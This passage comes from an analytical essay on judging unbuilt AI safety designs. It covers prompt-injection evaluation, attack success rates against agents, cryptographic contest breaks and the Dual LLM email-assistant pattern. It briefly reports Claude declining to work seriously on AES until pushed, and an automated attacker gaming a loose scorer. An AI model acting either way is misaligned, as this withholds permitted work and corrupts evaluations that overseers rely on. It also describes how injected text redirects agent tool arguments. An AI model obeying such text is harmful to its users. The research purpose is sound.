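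### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the move from images to language made an already difficult field harder. Image researchers can compare defenses under an agreed limit on how much a picture may change, but an attacker can put anything in an email. Researchers have no agreed measure of how much an email has changed, so they can't calculate anything like a certified radius, the amount of change within which a defense is proven to hold.

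Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier, because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it contains nothing useful. An attacker can also fool the judge. Rando and colleagues also warn that a defense which filters its output with a rule similar to the judge's can get a nearly perfect score without being secure, and Deep and colleagues' study has this problem. Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking when the attacker wants a particular action, such as a money transfer, because a program can check whether it happened.

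Automated attackers exploit loose scoring too. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, a reinforcement-learning attacker was supposed to make a model produce a target phrase. It raised its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repetition. Such gains were not evidence about the defense, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

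Researchers attacking image models can use gradient search, which takes little compute and usually beats anything a person could devise, but they have no equivalent for text yet. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that a gradient attack succeeded 24% of the time against Qwen3-4B, while a language model that rewrote its attempts succeeded 45% of the time without access to the target's internals. When an automated attack on a language model fails, it is often hard to tell whether the defense is good or the attack is poor. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat the test on the same system.

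### What has improved

The best models now resist attacks that would have defeated most models in 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

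If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 8 tries for an even chance of succeeding against the weakest model and about 139 against the strongest. An email provider is much more likely to notice 139 suspicious messages than 8. Participants also knew more than a real stranger would, because they could see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause. Still, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

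Hofer and colleagues found a similar difference between models. The search that succeeded 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B succeeded about 5% of the time against GPT-5, although at least one of four independent searches worked in 30% of cases. Attacks developed on the small models did not work on GPT-5. Unlike the attackers who practiced on a copy of an image detector, someone attacking GPT-5 apparently has to practice on GPT-5 itself, which gives its owner a chance to notice.

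Trained defenses may be improving too. A defense by He and colleagues trains a model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. The training rewards an automated attacker for finding new strategies, so that it doesn't settle on two templates. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. The worst result on Qwen3-4B was 3 successes in 40 cases, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%. These are the designers' own tests, and the low attack success rates other designers reported have not lasted. In some of the failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out.

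The strongest recent evidence of progress also shows its limits. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks people had devised in the public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether that meant the problem was solved. They built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and studied one another's best attempts. The attacker could query the target up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios.

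With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the results were:

| Target model | Scenarios resisted after 150 queries | Scenarios resisted at full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 5% | 1% |

Two other open models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also resisted only 1% of scenarios at full budget. Gemini 4 Argon is a large improvement on its predecessors, but the strongest attacker still beat it in about a third of the scenarios. It had resisted every scenario for 150 queries when the attackers were older Gemini models. A test result therefore becomes outdated when better attackers arrive, even if the defense stays the same.

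The 66% could be too low or too high for a real product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as recording a blood pressure reading nobody had asked for, so the model could not resist merely by recognizing an obviously harmful action. Both choices made the attacker's job easier. But the attackers in the main test could not apply what they learned in one scenario to the next. When the team allowed this in a separate test, the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted for 150 queries fell from 35% to 5%.

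Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted almost no attacks in the main test. In a smaller test with the outside protections switched on and malicious goals from AgentDojo, a weaker attacker with 25 queries succeeded against it in 6 of 80 scenarios. Too many conditions changed at once to say which protected the model, but an ordinary criminal with a few attempts may succeed much less often than the laboratory attackers in the main test.

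### Starting odds for a new defense

The studies by Zhan and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues cover 18 different defenses rather than 20, because both attacked prompt sandwiching and Protect AI's detector. Adaptive attacks got past each defense more than half the time in at least one setting. Even if the 18 were a random sample of similar defenses, as many as about 15% of such defenses could still withstand these attacks. The sample was not random, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of their test attacks could not have worked against those designs.

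The email gate is not in that excluded group, because the assistant reads strangers' mail before it decides what to send. If the gate's author reported a near-zero attack success rate on a static test, a reasonable starting estimate would be about a one in ten chance that the rate would stay near zero against a determined adaptive attacker. A claim that the gate stops most crude injections, or makes an attacker send a hundred emails instead of five, would deserve a much higher estimate, provided the gate let the owner's ordinary mail through.

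## The record of cryptographic designs in public contests

Most of the AI defenses above faced a determined outside attacker only because a research team happened to pick them. In public cryptography contests, by contrast, designers publish the whole algorithm, and rivals spend years trying to break it before anyone relies on it.

NIST runs the best-known public cryptography contests. In 2016 it asked for encryption and signature designs that would resist quantum computers, because a large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key cryptography now in use. A digital signature lets a phone or browser check who sent a message or a piece of software. Each team submitted a full specification, working software and a stated security goal, and anyone could post an attack to a public mailing list. A later contest for additional signature designs follows the same pattern. In *reminder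 about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025), writing for NIST, encouraged readers to attack the remaining designs and look for errors in their specifications and security proofs.

Suhl (2023), in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, told the designers of the entry EHTv3 that an attacker could forge its signatures after collecting 500,000 genuine ones. The calculation took about 122 hours on one processor core, and Suhl published the code so that others could run it.

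### What happened to 69 designs

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) tracks all 69 designs that NIST accepted in 2017. Bernstein had entered designs in the contest and helped break four others, so his count is not neutral, but the paper cites the attack behind every verdict and includes the data.

NIST required every design to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which it estimated would take 2¹⁴³ basic logic operations to break. Bernstein counted a design as broken if researchers had publicly shown, by November 2023, how to defeat its security goal in fewer operations. He assessed the smallest version that each team originally proposed and treated unclear cases as unbroken.

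This standard is strict enough that EMBLEM counts as broken even though the attack on it would take an estimated 2¹³⁶ operations, which nobody could carry out. But for 20 of the 33 broken designs, researchers either demonstrated an attack or described one that takes almost no computation.

Attackers broke 21 designs in the first round, which lasted about a year. Bernstein compared NIST's choices for the second round with the simpler rule of keeping every design that nobody had broken.

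| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken but not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Fewer of the professionally designed entries were secure than the 90% one might expect, even among those that had survived a year of public attack. NIST had called security its most important criterion, but the 28 survivors it chose did worse than the survivors as a whole. They included ten of the 12 that later failed, while a random choice of 28 would have included about seven.

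Bernstein calculates that a random selection would have had less than a 1% chance of doing this badly. A more standard calculation, which takes the 12 failures as given, gives a chance of about 4%. Both calculations treat the failures as independent, but one line of attack broke four of the ten designs together, and another broke two closely related ones. The evidence against NIST's selection is therefore weaker than either percentage suggests.

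Bernstein offers two possible explanations. NIST may have favored fast designs, which may have had smaller security margins. Or its choices may have attracted more attackers, in which case the 20 designs it passed over could contain flaws that nobody has looked for. If attackers broke six more of those 20 and none of NIST's choices, the comparison would reverse, so the count does not establish whether NIST chose badly. It also does not show that the contest produced bad standards, since all four designs NIST picked for standardization in 2022 remained unbroken in Bernstein's count.

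### SIKE and the extra points

SIKE, one of the ten, let two people, say Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listened. Its security came from a huge network of elliptic curves, equations with useful mathematical structure. Alice and Bob start at the same curve, take separate secret walks through the network and announce their endpoints. Each then continues from the other's endpoint, and they arrive at matching curves that give them the same key. The eavesdropper knows the endpoints but not the routes, and finding a route between two curves still appears to be very hard.

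Alice needs extra information to continue from Bob's endpoint, so Bob also announces where his walk carried two particular points on the starting curve. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover his route from these extra points.

The attacker guesses the start of the route and uses the extra points to test the guess. The test combines two curves into a two-dimensional surface and transforms it. If the guess is correct, the result splits back into two curves, which almost never happens after a wrong guess, so the attacker can work out the route a little at a time. In the smallest version of SIKE, Bob's route has 137 steps with three choices at each. That makes about 2²¹⁷ possible routes, but the attacker needs only a few guesses per step.

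Bernstein reports that the attack broke this version in about ten minutes on a single processor core, and that a later attack broke the largest version in 11 seconds. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists SIKE among the four designs kept for the contest's fourth round, a choice NIST made weeks before the break. SIKE's method had been public since 2011 and the theorem behind the test since 1997, but for 11 years nobody publicly combined the two.

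### HAWK and an unused symmetry

HAWK, a signature design, entered the later contest. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced in May 2026 that HAWK was one of nine designs remaining after 18 months of second-round evaluation. Its designers withdrew it two months later.

HAWK's secret key is a square table *B*, and its public key is

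*Q* = *B*ᵀ*B*,

where *B*ᵀ is *B* with its rows and columns swapped. If *B* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), then *Q* has rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). Anyone who finds a table that gives the same *Q* can sign as the owner. This is easy with four small whole numbers. In HAWK-512, the smallest version meant for real use, *B* has 1,024 rows when written out in ordinary numbers. The best attack its designers considered repeatedly searched for short vectors in a lattice, a repeating grid of points, in 452 dimensions.

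To keep its keys small, HAWK builds *B* from polynomials in a special number ζ, and swapping rows and columns also involves a change to those polynomials. This structure has a symmetry. Replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every odd power and turns *B* into a related table, τ(*B*). The new attack looks for

*V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*).

An attacker who does not know *B* cannot calculate *V* directly, but *V* satisfies equations that contain only public information. The solutions to these equations form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and *V* is one of its shortest vectors. An attacker who finds *V* can work back to a usable key. For HAWK-512, the largest search now needs 257 dimensions instead of 452.

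The work grows exponentially with the dimension *d*, by one common estimate as 2 to the power of 0.292*d*. HAWK's designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a challenge for attackers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Straznickas and Weis recovered its secret keys in a few hours on one server in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026).

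They estimate that the attack reduces the number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. That is still far more than any real attacker could perform, but it is below NIST's minimum, so Bernstein's rule would count the design as broken. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its small keys and signatures.

Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had not released, did most of the mathematical work for the attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person directing the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

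Human experts had come close to finding the attack. One of HAWK's designers had co-written a 2025 paper showing that an extra symmetry of the lattice would weaken the key, but nobody had found a usable one. In its May report, NIST had asked for more analysis of this part of the design, while noting that earlier techniques appeared not to apply. As with the WPA2 proofs, the attack could work even if HAWK's main security argument was correct. That argument related forging a signature to solving hard lattice problems, and the attack made one of those problems easier.

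Other proofs about HAWK did contain mistakes. In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026) refuted several additional security claims by choosing malformed public keys for which an all-zero signature was almost always valid. Parts of the published proofs had assumed that an attacker's keys would look like honestly generated ones.

Attack papers can be wrong too. In June 2026 Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) described a far more damaging attack on HAWK, whose speed depended on four untested assumptions. Saarinen spent two days programming the attack with AI assistance and found that one of them failed. The relevant step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of the problem, and in none of 51 when Saarinen doubled the size. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the mistake within days.

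### What survival is worth

In the 2017 contest, attackers broke 30% of the entries in about a year. They then broke 25% of the survivors over nearly five years, or about 6% a year. The first year under attack was therefore the most informative, but designs that survived it were still at risk.

How much survival should reassure anyone depends on how good the attackers are at finding flaws. If *p* is the share of designs with a flaw, and *q* is the chance that attackers find a flaw that exists, then the share of survivors with a flaw is

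*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

For the contest, *p* was at least 0.48. Attackers found 21 of the 33 known breaks in the first round, so *q* was at most 0.64. With these values, 25% of the survivors would be flawed, which matches Bernstein's count. Any undiscovered flaws would make the true share higher. If the attackers had been much weaker, with a *q* of 0.1, about 45% of the survivors would have been flawed.

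The number of people who could have attacked a design is a poor guide to *q*. The cryptographer Jean-Pierre Tillich co-wrote attacks on seven of the 33 broken designs. A design may have been public for years without much testing if nobody with the right specialty has examined it.

AI attackers raise *q* for new designs, but they also show how low it was for some old ones. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), Green argues that too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography to be certain that no good attacks remain. He notes that the HAWK attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

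Results on two ciphers suggest how much earlier scrutiny matters. Anthropic spent another $100,000 or so using the same model to attack AES, probably the most studied cipher. The model made the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is still far from practical, and the full cipher is unaffected. The model also attacked a version of LEA, a less studied cipher, with 13 of its 24 rounds. The best published attack needed about 2⁸⁶ steps, while the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The LEA result is preliminary, and two ciphers are weak evidence, but the difference is consistent with experts having already found the easier improvements against AES over years of study.

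Unclaimed prizes can also stop being good evidence that a design is secure. A research institute in Abu Dhabi offered money for breaking weakened versions of McEliece, an old encryption method. When the contest closed in 2024, the hardest challenge anyone had solved was rated 83, on a scale where each extra point doubles the work of a simple brute-force attack. Saarinen later used AI to help develop an attack that solved a challenge rated 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The attack works only for certain settings and does not break the version of McEliece now in an international standard.

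A failed AI attack does not prove a design secure either. Claude at first declined to work seriously on AES because it thought improvement was impossible, and it made progress only after a researcher pushed it to look for new ideas. During the HAWK work, one AI agent dismissed an idea that another agent developed into the successful attack. Anyone who cites a design's survival of AI attacks should report the model, the budget and the instructions, just as they would report how long human experts had tried.

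A design can also lose strength gradually. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026) describes a 2010 encryption proposal whose designers expected an attack to take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many small improvements to attacks have since brought the number far below that. Bernstein recommends using new encryption alongside an older, well-tested method, so that an attacker has to break both.

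### Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

A cryptographic break is usually easy to recognise. Anyone can check a stolen HAWK key by using it to sign a message. There is no equally simple check for whether the email gate let through something its owner would not have wanted.

The failure rates also measure different things. Cryptographers may reject a design because of an attack that would take longer than the age of the universe, whereas researchers carried out the attacks that beat the prompt-injection defenses. Bernstein's 48% therefore includes some failures that would never have hurt a user, and the rates do not show that an AI defense is about as likely to hold up as a contest entry.

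Surviving years of attacks is also weaker evidence when the system keeps changing. The mathematical definition of AES has stayed the same since 2001, so each year of failed attacks adds to the evidence from earlier years. A company may replace the model behind an email assistant several times in one year, and tests of the old model provide only limited evidence about the new one. The company also has no simple equivalent of doubling a key length when attacks improve.

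AI safety researchers could still copy parts of the contest process. They could publish a specification detailed enough for a stranger to build the system, along with a deliberately weakened version, like HAWK-256, on which attackers can demonstrate partial progress. Unimplemented proposals often lack such a specification, so rivals have no fixed target to attack.

Cryptographers also face an attacker that does not exist yet. None of the 33 breaks in Bernstein's count used a quantum attack, even though quantum computers were the reason for the contest. Researchers can at least estimate on paper how much computation a quantum attack would take, because they know which operations a quantum computer could perform. Nobody has a comparable description of what a future AI model could do to escape its controls.

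## What peer review, forum reception and expert opinion are worth

A safety design that exists only on paper can't earn trust by surviving years of public attack, as a cipher does. Its readers therefore tend to rely on other people's opinions, such as a conference's decision to accept the paper or a well-known researcher's comment that it is promising. How much those opinions should count depends on what the reviewers were looking for and how well anyone can tell from a written plan whether it will work.

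### What conferences ask for

Reviewers for machine-learning conferences usually fill in a form. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a study of research ideas, used a typical one, which asks for scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, soundness, effectiveness and overall quality. The form lists missing experiments among the faults under the lowest soundness score, and the effectiveness score depends on whether the method beat existing ones in tests. A reviewer of the email gate would have no results to score.

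Reviewers who demand experiments can reject good work that doesn't need them, such as Soares and colleagues' refutation of the indifference formula, which needed only arithmetic. They can also accept weak work when authors choose easy tests, as happened with the ICLR image defenses that Athalye and colleagues later broke.

ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, have also run tracks for position papers, which argue for a view and need no new experiments. A paper proposing an untested design could be accepted through one of these tracks. But a reviewer can recommend a position paper because it makes a clear case on an important subject, without believing that the design would work.

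### What forums ask for

LessWrong is a public forum that hosts much of the theoretical writing on AI alignment, and the Alignment Forum is its smaller, more selective companion. On both, authors can post an argument without an experiment or theorem to support it. They often begin by saying how confident they are. Readers vote and comment, and once a year LessWrong's users reassess the previous year's posts.

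Forum discussion suits unimplemented proposals better than conference review does, because a reader who finds a counterexample can post it the same day and the author can answer in public. But nobody has to look for one. A conference assigns reviewers to a paper, while a long technical post may attract votes from people who liked the introduction and no comments from anyone who checked the argument. A newcomer with a sound idea but unfamiliar vocabulary may get no readers. The yearly review gives objections time to appear, but it probably favors posts that people still remember.

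An author's statement of confidence is useful if it identifies the part most likely to be wrong. Unlike "70% confident", a statement such as "I'm fairly sure about the theorem but haven't thought much about how the gate would read a request" shows a critic where to start.

### Proposals that an AI model helped write

Both systems need readers with time to spare, and AI models have made theoretical papers much easier to write than to check. In October 2025 arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post their papers, began requiring computer science position papers and review articles to pass peer review at a journal or conference before being posted (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made papers, especially those without new results,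 "fast and easy to write".

A paper that presents a safety design with new theorems may still count as ordinary research, but one that mainly argues for an architecture could fall under the rule. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, whom MEXC quotes, objected that such papers come disproportionately from young people, people without much computing power and people at institutions with little publishing experience. They may also be unable to build what they propose.

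In October 2026 arXiv went further and limited each author to two new papers a month. According to its director, Cohen (2026), SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, spent about three months from November 2025 turning away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI, partly to relieve its moderators. None of these rules tests whether a particular paper is right, so whether a design appears on such a site is weak evidence about its quality.

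LessWrong's rules on AI writing concern who wrote a post's text. Its earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI text. It told established users to vouch for everything they posted and spend at least a minute per 50 words, or 100 minutes on a 5,000-word framework. Its replacement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to use a labeled block for any text that a model wrote or substantially revised, even if a person edited it afterwards. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, including posts by established users. Authors may still use AI for research, code and light editing.

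The moderators' reason matters when weighing a proposal, because a statement of confidence isn't evidence if nobody holds that confidence. A reader who asks an author "Why are you so confident in this claim?" may learn that a model wrote the sentence and the author doesn't believe it.

The researcher Neel Nanda objected that the rule seemed to cover several widely read posts that Nanda had written with AI help. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored them at zero. The detector therefore detects a writing style that many careless frameworks share. It will pass a mistaken argument written in the author's own words, and it may reject a correct one that a poor writer had a model rewrite.

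*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, advises people who have developed a theory in long conversations with a chatbot. Its warning signs include a lot of new terminology, no previous research in the field, and a chatbot that keeps saying how important the idea is. The post recommends asking a different model for a critical analysis of the theory, without saying whose it is. The next steps are to publicly register a prediction that could turn out false and run the experiment.

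One commenter thought the last part was too strict because plenty of good science involves no experiment or leaves the experiment to others. The commenter would ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has made the idea precise enough for others to use. This is a fairer test for an unimplemented design. The email gate's author could meet it by stating the threat model, explaining how the gate differs from earlier filters and naming a result that would refute the claim.

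Asking a second model to review a proposal takes little effort, but the verdict depends heavily on the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) gave models research proposals based on conference submissions and compared their verdicts with experts' judgments. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and approved every sound one. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Newer models may do better, but an author who reports that "an AI reviewed this and found no errors" should still say which model and prompt were used.

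Good writing is also a poor guide to whether an AI-written proposal will work. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

### How often experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced researchers agree about AI safety proposals that nobody has carried out. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 AI-written experiment plans from 1 to 5. Each plan had four reviewers, who read it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

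Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, others agreed 68% of the time. These cases made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Agreement would be lower on a typical pair, because Baig and colleagues chose these pairs for having a clear winner.

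The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In about a third of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or did not know about earlier work. A careful reviewer can fix all of these problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave, and settling this would probably take an experiment.

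A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The objection is accurate, since the paper's schedule allowed 90 minutes to read and 60 minutes to discuss all 15 proposals. More time would probably have prevented some of the misreadings.

The 77% measures how well one researcher's opinion predicts another's. Because nobody carried out the proposals, it doesn't measure how well either opinion predicts a result.

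### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Si and colleagues had researchers carry out 43 ideas that others had already scored as written proposals. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 24. Each idea was assigned at random to a researcher who had chosen its topic. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours building and testing their assigned ideas, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing whether a human or the AI wrote each idea.

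| Average score, 1 to 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas after testing | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |

On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 5 is just below the standard for a major conference and 3 is a clear rejection. The AI ideas scored higher at first but lower by the end. The final gap could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores almost certainly was not.

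In this study, an individual idea's score before testing did little to predict its score afterwards, even among the human ideas, where two of the three average scores barely moved. The correlation between overall scores before and after testing was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no help at all. The samples were small, and the true figure for human ideas could lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Scores given before testing may therefore be of some use, but this study found no sign of it.

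The reviewers' comments help explain the result. When reviewers had only a proposal to read, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". When reviewers saw results, they noticed weak comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple alternative, problems they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

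Reviewers had also credited some AI ideas for work that was never carried out. One idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another proposed having native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a potentially major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human studies in this way for six AI ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores.

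All 43 ideas were ways of prompting language models, and only six were about safety. The final scores are also opinions, although the reviewers had evidence to base them on. But most safety architectures are much more complicated than a prompting trick, and reviewers seem unlikely to find them easier to judge from a description.

Specialists in alignment also have trouble predicting which of their own ideas will work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared methods devised by AI agents with 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures in the study. They had up to eight hours to propose a way to train a failure such as deception or sycophancy out of a small open model. Chen and colleagues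 then implemented the ideas.

For each failure, they used three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

improvement = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Each method's score was the geometric mean of these figures, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed half the gap on every benchmark would score 0.5, while one that closed none of the gap on one benchmark and 90% on the rest would score zero. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

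The researchers' ideas covered seven failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three, every human idea scored zero or damaged the model's abilities. The scoring was strict, so some of those ideas may have helped on most of the benchmarks. Even so, experts who knew the subject and the benchmarks often proposed ideas that failed the tests they were meant to pass.

The comparison does not show that AI agents have better ideas than the researchers. Chen and colleagues say it is not direct, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods they tried. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Much of the advantage probably came from being able to test an idea, drop it and try another.

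### How far an endorsement should move a reader

An endorsement is evidence only if the reviewer would have been less likely to give it to a design that fails. To update on one, a reader multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

(chance of an endorsement if the claim is true) / (chance of an endorsement if it is false).

Suppose the email gate's author claims that almost no adaptive attack will succeed, and a reader starts with a one in ten chance that this is true, or odds of 1 to 9. If a reviewer judges such claims correctly 77% of the time, whether they are true or false, an endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and raises the chance to about 27%. If the reviewer is right 53% of the time, an endorsement raises the chance to about 11%.

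Even 27% is too high, because it treats researchers' agreement with each other on 92 unusually clear pairs as accuracy about results. A typical favorable opinion of an untested design should probably raise a 10% estimate to between 11% and 15%.

Five endorsements from reviewers who were each right 77% of the time would raise the chance to about 98% if their mistakes were independent. Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, because they read the same description and may share the same assumptions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a severe form of this problem, in which alignment research looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Counting signatures or votes on a proposal therefore adds much less evidence than it would if the mistakes were independent.

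A funder who needs opinions can get better ones by copying parts of TASTE's procedure. Reviewers should score the design separately, discuss their differences, score it again and say how confident they are. The funder can then give little weight to scores from unsure reviewers. Reviewers should also predict what an attack test will find, so that somebody can later check who was right.

Endorsements deserve more weight when they describe work that a reader can inspect. Suppose one reviewer calls the gate "a promising direction". Another reviewer reports that they listed every route by which mail can leave the assistant and found that all but the calendar pass through the gate. They also spent two days trying to get a message past the gate, with a language model playing its part, and failed. The second review is far more useful, even though it is less enthusiastic, because a reader can check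 the list of routes in an hour and rerun the attacks. It also shows that the design needs a change before anyone connects a calendar.

An unsupported criticism such as "This will never scale" should move a reader about as little as praise does, even when it comes from a famous researcher. A counterexample from an anonymous commenter can settle the matter if it stays within the threat model and the reader can follow each step. Reputation is still useful for deciding whose objections to read first and for judging claims the reader cannot check, such as whether a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics is correct.

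## What building a design reveals: the two-model assistant, 2023 to 2026

Reviewers seldom learn whether they judged an untested design correctly, because hardly anyone builds one. One exception is an email assistant proposed in a blog post in April 2023. Over the next three years, other people found a flaw in the design, built a successor, attacked the successor, proved theorems about a related system and counted the tasks that the protection made impossible. The idea also became influential. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work as converging on security rules enforced outside the model, rather than on training the model to refuse.

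### A blog post and one scenario

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the owner's request and can use tools, for example to send mail, but never sees anything a stranger wrote. The quarantined model reads strangers' text and has no tools. Willison assumed that an attacker might take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and stores each piece of untrusted text in a variable, showing the privileged model only the variable's name.

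In the post's example, the owner asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model directs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and, on the privileged model's command, shows VAR2 to the owner. If the email contained an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model would receive that instruction, and it can't delete anything.

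Willison reported no working version, but he immediately named several weaknesses. An attacker who hijacked a summary could use it to persuade the owner to copy private data to an outside website. An owner who pasted a stranger's text into a request would send it straight to the privileged model. The design was also complicated, and a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would make the whole effort useless. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" and asked readers for a better one.

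### A correct plan with the wrong address

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a weakness that was not on Willison's list. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a correct plan: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and if an attacker wrote part of the notes, it may return the attacker's address as Bob's. The controller then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. As with the plan-then-execute pattern, an attacker can change the details passed to the tools, though not which tools are used.

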